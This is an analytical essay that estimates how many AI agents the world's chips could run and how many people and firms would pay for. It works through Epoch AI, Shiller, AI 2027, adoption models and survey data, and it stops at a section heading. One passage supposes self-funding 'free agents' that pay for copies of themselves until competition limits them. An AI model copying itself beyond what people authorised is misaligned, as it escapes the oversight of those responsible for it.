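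Epoch AI's own estimate, published in October 2025, compares the text that models produce with the text that a person would have to produce to do the same work:

workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens one worker needs per day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first started from hardware: OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 44% of which ran models for users. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, these chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. The second started from usage: ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each. Software developers who pay for direct access to the models added perhaps another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in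 July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

The number of tokens that a worker needs is much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI again used two methods:

- People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.
- METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, has measured how long its software tasks take people. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 0.8 to 8 million tokens to match a day's work. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

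Combining these gives the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, and the estimate of 80 million based on thinking speed is well inside the interval.

Larger numbers also appear in the same article. Epoch AI writes that the brain method's 100,000 is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, which is between the results from METR's tasks and from thinking speed, so the comparison may be left over from an earlier draft. The article also mentions effects on the jobs of "tens of millions of workers". This is compatible with 7 million because it refers to the people affected, not the amount of labour. If AI took over a fifth of the tasks in each job, 7 million full-time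 equivalents would be spread across 35 million jobs.

The weak point is the ratio of human tokens to machine tokens, which varies by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person to translate text, if human tokens are estimated from thinking speed, but more for METR's software tasks. An average over all work would have to weight each kind of task by its share of the total, and nobody has done this. The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is also a guess, and most of those messages come from conversations rather than long agent tasks.

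The October estimate is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 1.6 times the total in that estimate. Roughly half were used to run models for users and half for research, including training. With the same model and share of hardware, 7 million workers would become 11 million within a few months. A worker count that gives only the year can therefore be off by half because of hardware growth alone.

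The method is also limited as a way to find an upper bound, because the usage-based figure records what customers asked for in 2025 and the hardware-based figure assumes that chips run at 5% to 30% of their rated speed. An upper bound would require estimates of the most tokens the hardware could produce and the fewest tokens that could do a day's work.

### Giving agents a fixed share of the world's computing power

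The fourth method starts from all the AI hardware in the world. Shiller uses it to estimate the supply of digital minds, as a check on separate estimates of demand:

minds = F × x / b

F is the total speed of the world's AI chips in FLOP per second, x is the share that goes to digital minds, and b is the speed one mind needs.

For F, Shiller sets out five scenarios, which differ in how long chips keep improving and how much the world spends on them. All start in 2025 with annual production equivalent to about 5 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per second in total. In the moderate scenario, computing power per dollar doubles three times in eight years and once more in the next five, while spending on chips rises tenfold by 2032 to about $1 trillion a year. In the "rather optimistic" scenario, computing power per dollar doubles six times in 15 years and spending rises 25-fold.

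For b, Shiller considers brains but prefers small language models. Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP to process 100 tokens (2 FLOP × 7 billion × 100). Shiller treats this as one second of a mind's activity. In the moderate scenario, the world's chips reach 6.16 × 10^23 FLOP a second in 2030. A share of 0.01% would then run

6.16 × 10^23 × 0.0001 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12) = 44 million minds.

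The table shows how the results grow, and what happens if each mind needs as much computing power as a human brain.

| Year | Moderate growth, 0.01% share, Llama-2 7B | Rather optimistic growth, 0.1% share, Llama-2 7B | Moderate growth, 0.01% share, human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 44 million | 508 million | 62,000 |
| 2035 | 532 million | 13.8 billion | 745,000 |
| 2040 | 1.7 billion | 113 billion | 2.3 million |
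| 2045 | 2.2 billion | 249 billion | 3.1 million |
| 2050 | 2.3 billion | 284 billion | 3.3 million |

Growth slows after 2040 because Shiller assumes that chips stop improving and production levels off, so new chips only replace old ones. These figures count minds active at the same moment, so the number of individuals could be much higher.

Replacing Llama-2 7B with the brain divides every result by about 700. The share of computing power that goes to digital minds matters as much, and Shiller considers anything from 0.001% to 10% possible, while admitting that these limits "aren't particularly principled". The values of 0.01% and 0.1% are guesses about how useful digital minds will be compared with all other uses of chips.

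Setting x to 1 gives an upper bound, which in the moderate scenario is 440 billion minds in 2030, or about 50 for every person alive. This assumes that chips always run at their rated speed and that Llama-2 7B, which is far too weak for most agent work, is good enough. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing power would cut the number to 4.4 billion.

Electricity could also limit the total. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity would power about 10^23 FLOP a second with current chips. The moderate scenario for 2030 requires six times that much computing power, but energy efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, and five years at that rate would reduce the requirement to just over 1% of the world's electricity. In this scenario, power seems unlikely to be a hard limit by 2030, although delivering it to the right places could still cause delays.

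Two numerical slips in Shiller's paper could mislead anyone who reuses its figures. The introductory example divides 0.1% of 2 × 10^25 FLOP a second among minds that need 10^18 each, and gives the result as "two thousand" minds. The correct number is twenty thousand, which appears in brackets beside the words. Shiller also says the larger model, Llama-3 405B, needs 8 × 10^14 FLOP per 100 tokens, but 2 × 405 billion × 100 is about 8 × 10^13, so any count that uses this benchmark will be ten times too low. Neither slip affects the table.

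### Converting copies into workers

The training-hardware method and Shiller's method count copies running at a given moment, as the chip-based estimates do. To express them as workers by time, a forecaster multiplies twice:

full-time equivalents = copies × (168 / 40) × speed relative to a person

The first factor is the 4.2 for nonstop running, and the second allows for copies that think or write faster than people do.

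AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate AI research by 2027. In its compute supplement, Dean projects that by the end of that year a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. These copies would match 4.2 million employees in hours alone, or 210 million when speed is included, which is more than the entire American workforce.

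The detailed tables in the same document give a lower figure, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. Dean's summary equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. On that basis, 430 tokens a second is about 32 times human speed, and the copies equal 81 million full-time workers. If people think at 380 words a minute, as Epoch AI assumes, the same copies run at 51 times human speed and the total goes back up to 128 million. Choosing the slower of these two plausible human speeds therefore raises the number of workers by more than half.

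Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies. Dean calculates this trade-off for 1,000 specialised chips that a leading company might design for itself by 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If each chip held a full set of weights and served 440 users at once, the chips could run 440,000 copies in parallel at 45 tokens a second each. If the model were instead spread over ten chips and served only ten users at once, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The chips couldn't run the largest number of copies at the highest speed, so multiplying those two figures would overstate their total output.

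Some worker counts already include the extra hours. Epoch AI divides a full day of OpenAI's output by what one person thinks in eight hours, so its estimate of 80 million workers based on thinking speed corresponds to only about 26 million streams running around the clock. Multiplying the 80 million by 4.2 would count the night hours twice, so the only adjustment it needs is a factor of 7/5 for weekends. The LessWrong post raises its average estimate from 2.8 billion AGIs to 67 billion by applying a factor of 3 because AGIs don't sleep, 4 for several developers building AGI, and 2 for switching the training hardware to running copies. The factor of 3 belongs in a count of workers, but the other two change the amount of hardware, and none of the three makes the original average more reliable.

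### How AI 2027's forecast has done so far

AI 2027 is unusual in giving dates for both computing power and copies, so part of it can now be compared with later estimates.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 21 million |
| Leading company, average for 2025 | 1 million | about 0.9 million |
| Leading company's share of the world stock, end of 2025 | 9% | 8% |
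| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $50 billion |
| xAI, end of 2025 | about 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 0.6 million |
| Largest known training run | 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10^27 by February 2026 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

In the figure for the world stock, each of the 8.5 million GB200s and GB300s implied by Epoch AI's sales data counts as 2.5 H100s. The figures for OpenAI and xAI come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which is based on financial filings, companies' disclosures about electrical power, and Epoch AI's own analysis of data centres. OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and averaged about 0.9 million over the year if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The 90% interval for the later figure runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the close match with Dean's forecast is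 partly luck.

Spending has exceeded the forecast. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples again in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it will average about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with Dean's forecast of 4 million.

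The forecast was less accurate for xAI, now part of SpaceX, which ended 2025 with less than half the expected hardware. Training runs also appear to be smaller than forecast. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, was half the size expected by May 2025 and an eighth of the size expected by February 2026. But leading developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs, so there may have been larger ones.

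Dean expects there to be 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2027, of which 96 million ship from 2025 onwards. Li and Bye's highest estimate is based on 33 million GB300-equivalents, or about 82 million H100-equivalents, over the same three years. The two projections differ by less than a fifth, although they were made 18 months apart and one draws on several bottlenecks in chip production while the other draws on memory alone.

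The number of copies is harder to check, because Dean's first forecast is for early 2027, when 300,000 copies would run at 230 tokens a second. Dean counts only AIs that do research inside one company, and gives them 6% of that company's compute, or about 1% of the world's, by the end of 2027. If all the world's hardware ran such copies equally well, there would be about 60 million at 430 tokens a second. That is within Stewart's range of 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, although Dean's copies write much faster than most commercial services and run on specialised chips that the rest of the world wouldn't have.

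So AI 2027's hardware forecast has held up well, and its estimates of the number of copies are plausible if leading models are about as large as Dean assumed. The same evidence doesn't support the claim that the copies would be superintelligent, which depends on a separate forecast of rapid progress in algorithms.

### Why hours are not the same as work

A full-time equivalent calculated from hours or tokens measures how long AI runs or how much text it produces, not whether anyone could use the result. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and its staff have since tested how many of their own tasks it can do.

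*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes testing AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the testers judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. Mantell and Stewart report in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on more open-ended ones.

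Newer models led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on its index of general AI capability. This is a small test at one research organisation, and firms with more routine work might well get better results. But the tasks come from real jobs, and the people judging them know what good work looks like.

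Results for freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid project, such as an architectural drawing or a web application, at least as well as the professional who originally did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. But Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole jobs. An employee also has to find out what needs doing, deal with changing instructions and notice when a project is going wrong.

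Multiplying a worker count by a success rate is a poor way to correct it, because success is not spread evenly across tasks. This method would count 210 million equivalents that completed 15.8% of projects acceptably as 33 million real workers. For tasks that agents do reliably, a fraction of the available copies might be enough to do all the work anyone wants done. If agents fail at a kind of project, running more copies mostly produces more failed attempts, which somebody still has to check.

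## Estimating how many agents people and firms would deploy

The world's chips may be able to run more or fewer agents than people and firms want to pay for. A simple way to estimate the demand ceiling, D(p), is to assign each person or firm a threshold and assume that they start deploying agents once the benefit exceeds it.

### The threshold model

Suppose that a firm is considering an agent for a certain kind of task. The agent succeeds with probability R, and a success is worth v. Each attempt costs p to run, and an employee has to spend time worth e on instructing the agent and checking its work. A failure does damage worth L. The firm gains from using the agent if

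R v > p + e + (1 − R) L

The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side adds up the price, the effort and the expected cost of failure. The same condition applies to someone who wants an agent to book travel or sort email, though v and L are then harder to express in money. Total demand is

D = M × F × k

M is the number of people or firms in the market, F is the share of them for whom the inequality holds, and k is the average number of agents each adopter runs.

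Suppose a task costs a firm $40 in wages, an agent's attempt costs $3, and instructing and checking the agent costs $4. If a failure does $20 of damage, the firm should use the agent if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. If the mistake would reach a customer and cost $200, the agent has to succeed more than 86% of the time. Two firms offered the same agent at the same price can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions.

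Forecasts of very large numbers of agents often leave out whether each additional agent would be worth its price. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues project trillions of agents and attribute the growth to cloud microservices, systems built from many cooperating agents, and the spread of AI onto local devices. These changes could make a hundred agents per device technically possible, but the projection doesn't include what anyone would pay for the hundredth. In Qian and Liu's model, the number of agents grows by a fixed amount each year, regardless of what they cost.

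### Making the model an upper bound

A forecaster can get an upper bound from the threshold model by assuming that effort is zero, that everyone who would ever adopt does so immediately, and that every adopter runs as many agents as the heaviest users do. If agents also never fail, the inequality reduces to v > p, and F is the share of people to whom an agent is worth more than its price.

The most inflated estimate comes from assuming that everyone would run as many agents as the heaviest users do. The top 1% of daily users inside OpenAI run the equivalent of at least 2.5 agents around the clock. If each of the world's roughly 5.2 billion adults did the same, they would need 13 billion concurrent sessions, about seven times Li and Bye's highest estimate of supply. Few bus drivers or shopkeepers have enough suitable work for that many agents. Even so, 13 billion isn't an entirely safe upper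 bound, because the heaviest users may run more agents next year.

### A worked example with incomes

Forecasters can't easily observe what an agent is worth to someone who has never had one. They can use income as a proxy, assuming that adults deploy an agent when it costs less than a certain share of their income.

The *World Inequality Report 2022*, by Lucas Chancel, Thomas Piketty and colleagues, puts the average adult's income in 2021 at $23,380, adjusted for differences in local prices. The poorest half of adults received 8.5% of all income and the richest tenth received 52%. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, comes close to both figures if the curve's standard deviation is 1.35. It gives 8.9% and 53%, with a median income of about $9,400. The share of adults who deploy an agent is then

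F = 1 − Φ( ln(p / 9,400s) / 1.35 )

Here p is the price per year, s is the share of income that people will spend, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If an agent costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, and people will pay up to 2% of their income for it, they need to earn at least $12,000 a year to buy one. That is 0.18 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so 43% of adults, or 2.2 billion people, earn enough. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of income and for ten agents per person.

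| Share of income | Income needed for one agent | Agents, one each | Agents, ten each, if the share applies to each agent | Agents, ten each, if the share applies to the total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24,000 | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 0.4 billion |
| 2% | $12,000 | 2.2 billion | 22 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 5% | $4,800 | 3.6 billion | 36 billion | 5.9 billion |

Raising the share from 1% to 5% almost triples the number of adopters. The increase isn't larger because many people near the bottom of the distribution can't afford an agent in either case. How the estimate handles ten agents per person matters far more. Someone willing to spend 2% of their income on one agent would have to spend up to 20% on ten. If all ten have to fit within the 2%, only people earning more than $120,000 qualify, and the total falls to 1.5 billion agents, fewer than when people deploy one each. Multiplying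 the number of adopters by ten without raising the income threshold therefore overstates demand by a factor of about 14.

A forecaster can also avoid guessing the number of agents per person. If people spend at most a share s of their income on agents, then

D ≤ s Y / p

where Y is the total income of all adults, about $122 trillion. With 2% and $240 a year, the limit is 10 billion agents. It holds however unequal incomes are and however many agents each person runs, so it is a sounder bound than 22 billion.

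These figures probably overstate what people in poor countries could pay. The income data are adjusted for local prices, but a developer that charges everyone the running cost won't charge less where food and rent are cheap. On the other hand, incomes and populations have grown since 2021.

If each of the 2.2 billion agents ran for two hours a day, about 190 million sessions would be running at once on average. That is slightly more than 170 million, the top of Stewart's range for the most capable models, but only a tenth of Li and Bye's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. So at this price, hardware might limit the number of agents if everyone insisted on the best models, but not if they accepted cheaper ones.

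Demand from firms needs a separate estimate, because firms compare an agent's cost with the value of its work, not with anyone's income. One reference point is the paid work that people do now. If roughly 3.5 billion workers each worked 40 hours a week, and agents did all of that work at human speed, it would take about 830 million agent sessions running around the clock. The number could be higher, since firms might also use agents for work that nobody does today, or run several attempts at a task and keep the best. But many billions of agents could work nonstop only if there were a lot of new work for them.

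### How reliable an agent has to be

For many tasks, the alternative to an agent is a chatbot, which answers questions but leaves the user to act on the answers. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, work out how reliable an agent has to be before a user should prefer it. The expected cost of a task in their framework has three parts: the time it takes, including supervision; the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of failure; and the friction of switching between programs and dealing with interruptions. The agent costs no more than the chatbot if

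R_agent ≥ R_chat + (c_time Δτ + c_fric Δφ) / C

Δτ is the extra time the agent takes compared with the chatbot, and Δφ is the extra friction. The two coefficients convert these into costs, and C is the average cost of a failure. If the agent is slower or more disruptive, it has to fail less often to compensate. If it saves time and friction, users should prefer it even when it is somewhat less reliable than the chatbot.

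Alpay and Alpay illustrate the condition with 200 simulated tasks. The chatbot succeeds about 60% of the time and the agent about 80%, but the agent adds 0.3 units of time and 0.1 units of friction. Since the average loss from a failure is 1 unit, the threshold is about 0.6 + 0.4 / 1 = 1. The agent would have to succeed every time, so the users stay with the chatbot.

This result depends on leaving out the value of success. The framework's formula for the net value of a task includes it, but the threshold is based only on costs. Including this value changes the denominator to C + v. If a success is worth 1 unit, the threshold falls to 0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8, and the same agent breaks even. The required reliability is quite sensitive to what the forecaster counts as a benefit.

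A more reliable but slower agent is more attractive when failures cause larger losses, because avoiding each failure saves more. It is worth using on any task where the loss from a failure is greater than the extra time and friction divided by the gain in reliability. In the simulation, this threshold is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 units, but no task has a loss from failure above 1.5 units, so the agent is not worth using on any of them.

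But the formula treats an agent's failure as no more harmful than a chatbot's. A user who notices a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it, while an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the files. If each agent failure in the simulation did three times as much harm, the expected harm would be 0.6 units for the agent and 0.4 for the chatbot, even though the agent fails half as often. Users would then have a reason to avoid agents. A forecaster estimating an upper bound can ignore reliability, because requiring it can only reduce the number of adopters.

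### From thresholds to adoption over time

Alpay and Alpay also apply the threshold to whole collections of tasks. In the long run, people use agents for every task on which the gain is positive, so the eventual level of adoption, U, is the share of all tasks that pass this test, weighted by how often they come up. Before then, some people try the agent out of curiosity and give up. Adoption at time t is

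A(t) = N₀ e^(−αt) + U (1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the initial use from novelty, which fades at rate α, while useful adoption grows at rate β. If novelty fades quickly, adoption dips before it recovers. If useful adoption grows quickly enough, total adoption temporarily rises above U, because lasting users arrive before everyone who is only trying the agent has left. A forecaster who wants a bound for every date should therefore use N₀ + U instead of U.

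The framework comes with some data on how effort affects adoption. Alpay and Alpay report a randomized trial in which 850 users got versions of a tool that were built into their usual software to different degrees. Users of the most integrated version switched programs 2.8 times an hour, compared with 8.3 for the least integrated, and β was twice as high. At those rates, useful adoption would get halfway to its final level in about three weeks instead of six. If this holds elsewhere, adoption would be much faster under the zero-effort assumption than with clumsy software.

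There are reasons to be cautious about these data. The paper also fits the curve to 18 months of use by 1,200 workers at an unnamed Fortune 500 company, and reports that adoption reached its lowest point after 18.3 weeks. But the low point should come at ln(αN₀ / βU) / (α − β), which is about five weeks with the published parameters. The algebra of the threshold doesn't depend on these data, but the measured rates need confirmation from another source.

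### When people copy each other

In the models so far, one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's. The sociologist Mark Granovetter dropped this assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person acts once enough others have. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people. One will riot even if nobody else does, the next will join if one other person is rioting, the next if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first rioter sets off the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots.

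Adoption of agents could spread similarly if firms wait for their competitors or people wait for their friends. Let G(x) be the share of people who would adopt agents if a share x already had. Adoption stops growing where G(x) = x. There can be several such points, and a small difference at the start can determine which one a society reaches. The average of people's thresholds is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. An upper bound has to use the highest of these points.

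An agent's value can also depend on how many other people have agents. An agent that arranges meetings is more useful when the other participants have agents that can reply at once. If a forecaster measures v while few people have agents, the estimate of demand may be too low. For an upper bound, v should be the value an agent would have if everyone else already had one.

Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth Model for Consumer Durables* (1969) describes how adoption spreads over time. In each period, some of the people who haven't yet bought the product do so independently, at rate g, and others imitate earlier buyers, at a rate h multiplied by the share who already have it. If the number of eventual adopters is K, the number by time t is

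A(t) = K (1 − e^(−(g+h)t)) / (1 + (h/g) e^(−(g+h)t))

Marketing researchers have found average values of roughly 0.03 a year for g and 0.38 for h across many products. With these values, about 4% of eventual adopters have the product after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. If the 2.2 billion adults in the income example followed this curve, about 740 million would have an agent after five years.

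Bass's model takes the ceiling, K, as an input, so we can't use it to estimate how many people will eventually want an agent. It estimates how far below K adoption is likely to be on a particular date, which can matter more than K itself for a forecast only a year or two ahead. The model's curve never falls, because it counts first purchases and ignores people who stop using agents. It therefore describes how many people have tried agents better than how many are running them.

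### Shiller's estimate by use

The most detailed estimate of demand is Shiller's, published in January 2026. It starts from the purposes for which people might want digital minds, estimates a market for each, and adds up the results.

A digital mind in this study is an AI system with enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the capacity to learn and change, and flexible intelligence. Each trait scores from 1 to 3, and the system's degree of mindedness is the squared total divided by 225. Virtual friends score 0.87 and virtual employees 0.36. A coding agent with no lasting identity might not qualify, while a companion that only talks could qualify even though it is not an agent that pursues tasks with tools.

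The uses fall into three groups. The first is social, and includes virtual friends, tutors, therapists and pets, as well as robot pets, lovers and nannies. The second is workers, including personal assistants, employees, researchers, robot labourers and military drones. The third and most speculative is systems with lives or roles of their own, such as characters in games, replicas of dead people, inhabitants of simulated worlds, and "free agents" that choose their own goals.

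For each use, Shiller simulates many possible futures by drawing values at random from a range for each input:

1. The year when the first viable product appears, if it ever does.
2. The number of potential customers and how fast that number grows.
3. The share of them who adopt at launch, how fast this share grows, and its maximum.
4. The number of units per customer.
5. The share of products that fit the category and the share of those that qualify as digital minds.

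The number of digital minds in a given year is the number of customers multiplied by the share who have adopted, the units per adopter and the qualifying shares. This is close to the M × F × k of the threshold model, but the adoption rates are guessed directly rather than derived by comparing a price with a benefit, so this model can't show how demand would change if agents became ten times cheaper.

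Robot pets are an example of how the inputs combine. There is a 50% chance that no viable product ever appears. If one does, it arrives around 2028 to 2032. The potential customers are 5% to 25% of the world's pet owners, growing by about 4% a year. Between 0.25% and 2% of them buy at launch. That share then changes by −10% to 150% a year and levels off at 10% to 30%. Four out of five buyers have one robot and the rest have two, an average of 1.2.

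With mid-range values for every input, adoption would start at about 0.7% of potential customers, grow by 70% a year, and reach its maximum of 20% in the seventh year. Ignoring market growth, there would then be about 3.6 robot pets per hundred pet owners (15% × 20% × 1.2). Using the top of each range and assuming two robots per buyer gives an upper bound of 15 per hundred.

The totals for all uses are as follows.

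| Year | Sum of medians | Sum of means | Sum of 97.5th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The jump from 4.8 million to 253 million in five years comes mostly from launch dates and the rapid growth that follows. Shiller thinks today's language models could in principle serve as virtual friends, but that no company has yet offered a fully convincing one. The median is zero when most simulated futures still lack a viable product, however popular that product would be once it existed.

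The next table shows the largest uses in 2035. Its last column converts the mean into concurrent sessions, based on how long each digital mind would be active.

| Use | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile | Active time | Mean, in concurrent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants or guides | 204 million | 388 million | 1.9 billion | 2 hours a week (guides) | 5 million |
| Game and role-play characters | 28 million | 615 million | 5.6 billion | not given | – |
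| Virtual pets | 14 million | 62 million | 420 million | 5 to 100 hours a year | under 1 million |
| Virtual friends | 7 million | 228 million | 1.9 billion | 6 hours a week | 8 million |
| Virtual employees | 0 | 176 million | 1.3 billion | nonstop | 176 million |
| Virtual researchers | 0 | 7 million | 41 million | nonstop, at ten times human speed | 70 million |
| Inhabitants of simulations | 0 | 940 million | 8.5 billion | nonstop | 940 million |

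The first row combines two uses because the paper gives identical figures for assistants and for guides, such as tutors and therapists. The medians add up to 253 million only if the 204 million is counted once and the other use adds very little, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Either way, one use makes up four-fifths of the median total for 2035. Most of that total would disappear if people wanted assistants or tutors without personalities.

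That makes people's comfort with human-like AI one of the biggest uncertainties. Shiller writes that companies might make their products blander to avoid controversy, or people might grow fond of systems they first accepted for practical reasons. The results also assume that the world's middle class keeps growing. If AI destroyed office jobs and left most people poorer, they would have less money for digital companions.

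### Why the percentiles don't add up

As Shiller says, the column of 97.5th percentiles assumes that every use turns out exceptionally popular in the same future. The total probably has less than a 2.5% chance of being too low, because great success in one use doesn't guarantee success in the others.

Adding the 97.5th percentiles for separate uses can greatly overstate the 97.5th percentile of their total. For example, if 16 independent uses each have a 3% chance of producing a billion digital minds and otherwise produce none, the 97.5th percentile for each use is a billion, and the sum is 16 billion. But the chance that more than two of the uses succeed is only about 1%, and the 97.5th percentile of the total is 2 billion, an eighth of that sum.

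Adding medians can also underestimate the total. Suppose each of the 16 uses independently had a 10% chance of deploying a billion agents and otherwise deployed none. Every median would be zero, and so would their sum, but at least one use would succeed in 81% of futures, and the median total would be a billion. The uses with a median of zero in Shiller's study, such as virtual employees and simulations, could therefore make the true median for 2035 higher than 253 million. The means of the uses do add up to the mean of the total, whether or not the uses are related, but a few extreme futures strongly affect them.

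Cheap computing power or wide social acceptance would increase nearly all the uses at once, which brings the true 97.5th percentile closer to the sum of the individual percentiles than it would be if the uses were independent. Some uses also compete, since one system might serve the same person as assistant, friend and therapist. Shiller counts these roles as separate minds and calls this a significant limitation, but one unlikely to change the results radically. Adding the percentiles is a reasonable precaution for an upper bound when nobody knows how strongly the uses are correlated.

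The study's estimate is still not an upper bound on the number of AI agents. It leaves out systems that do useful work without resembling a person, and these could easily be the majority. Its median for virtual employees is zero, largely because firms may prefer collections of specialised software to anything with a personality. It also ignores digital minds that people create but hardly use, such as nine AI therapists that a user tries before settling on the tenth. To estimate the demand for agents, a forecaster would have to set the share that qualifies as digital minds to 1 and add uses, such as coding, that don't require a digital mind.

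### Which kinds of demand level off

The number of people limits the number of agents in some uses but not others. Someone can talk to only so many virtual friends, and Shiller sees no obvious reason for a virtual friend to be active for longer than its owner spends with it. AI tutors, pets and nannies have similar limits. Once everyone who wants a companion has one, lower prices can lead people to get a second or a third, but they would have to divide the same free hours among them.

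Research has no such limit, because nobody has to pay attention to an AI researcher while it works. Shiller suggests that fields such as mathematics and biochemistry could use almost unlimited computing power. In the study's projections, the mean number of virtual researchers grows about 120-fold between 2035 and 2050, from 7 million to 862 million, while the number of virtual friends grows fivefold. Simulated worlds could grow similarly, since their inhabitants interact mainly with each other.

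These uses matter even more when measured in running time. Virtual friends outnumber virtual employees in the projected means for 2035, but the employees need about 20 times as many concurrent sessions. The inhabitants of simulations need more concurrent sessions than all the other uses in the table combined. This figure is very uncertain, because simulations meet no obvious need and many people might object to them.

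Even if there is always more research to do, people and firms will add agents only while each additional one is worth its running cost. The thousandth agent working on a problem may repeat what the first 999 have tried, or produce results faster than laboratories can test them. The number at which another agent stops being worth its cost depends on the subject and the price, and can't be estimated from the size of the human population. For research and simulation, the supply of chips may be the best upper bound a forecaster has.

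Agents that earned enough to cover their own costs would further weaken the link between the number of agents and the human population. Shiller expects few free agents, since people have little reason to build them, but notes that some might reproduce if no regulation prevented it, and that their numbers could then become very large. The consumer model excludes this possibility because it covers only what customers buy. Under open access, an agent that earned more than its running cost could pay for copies of itself, and the number of copies would grow until competition drove their earnings down to the price of the chips.

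## Checking adoption assumptions against surveys and stated plans

Each demand ceiling so far depends on a guess about who would adopt. The income example assumed that people would spend up to 2% of their income on an agent, which meant 43% of the world's adults could buy one at $20 a month. A forecaster can test a guess like this by asking people for the highest price they would pay and counting how many name $20 or more. Repeating the count at other prices gives a demand curve, the share of adopters F at each price p.

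### Building a demand curve

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They defined an AI agent as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and take actions by itself to achieve goals the user sets. Each respondent considered nine tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, and entered what they would pay per month for an automated version. The 2,426 usable answers give this curve:

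| Price per month | Share of answers at or above that price |
|---|---|
| More than $0 | 69.5% |
| $5 | about 50% |
| $15 | about 25% |
| $60 | about 5% |
| $250 | about 1% |

Joining the points with straight lines on logarithmic scales gives a share of about 18% at $20. Under the 2% rule, most American adults would buy at that price, because they earn at least $12,000 a year. The rule therefore seems to greatly overestimate how many people would buy.

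However, these answers are prices for one task, and one subscription could cover many. The median answer was $8.99 for workplace tasks, $3 for travel, $2 for mental health and $5 for each of the other six areas. Someone who gave the median answer every time would value the whole set at about $44 a month. If people add up their valuations, perhaps half or more would pay $20 for an agent that covered all nine areas. If they have a fixed sum in mind for AI, the share willing to pay $20 could stay near 18%. Wheeler and colleagues priced each task separately, so their data don't show which is right. A survey designed to test a forecast should describe one agent, list what it can do and ask for a single price.

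The sample was also keener on AI than the general public. Everyone in it had used AI, and 54% used language models at least daily. If 18% of the world's 5.2 billion adults bought an agent for one task, there would be about 940 million buyers instead of the 2.2 billion in the income example. The true number is probably lower, because most of the world is poorer than the United States and less familiar with AI.

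### How much people would hand over

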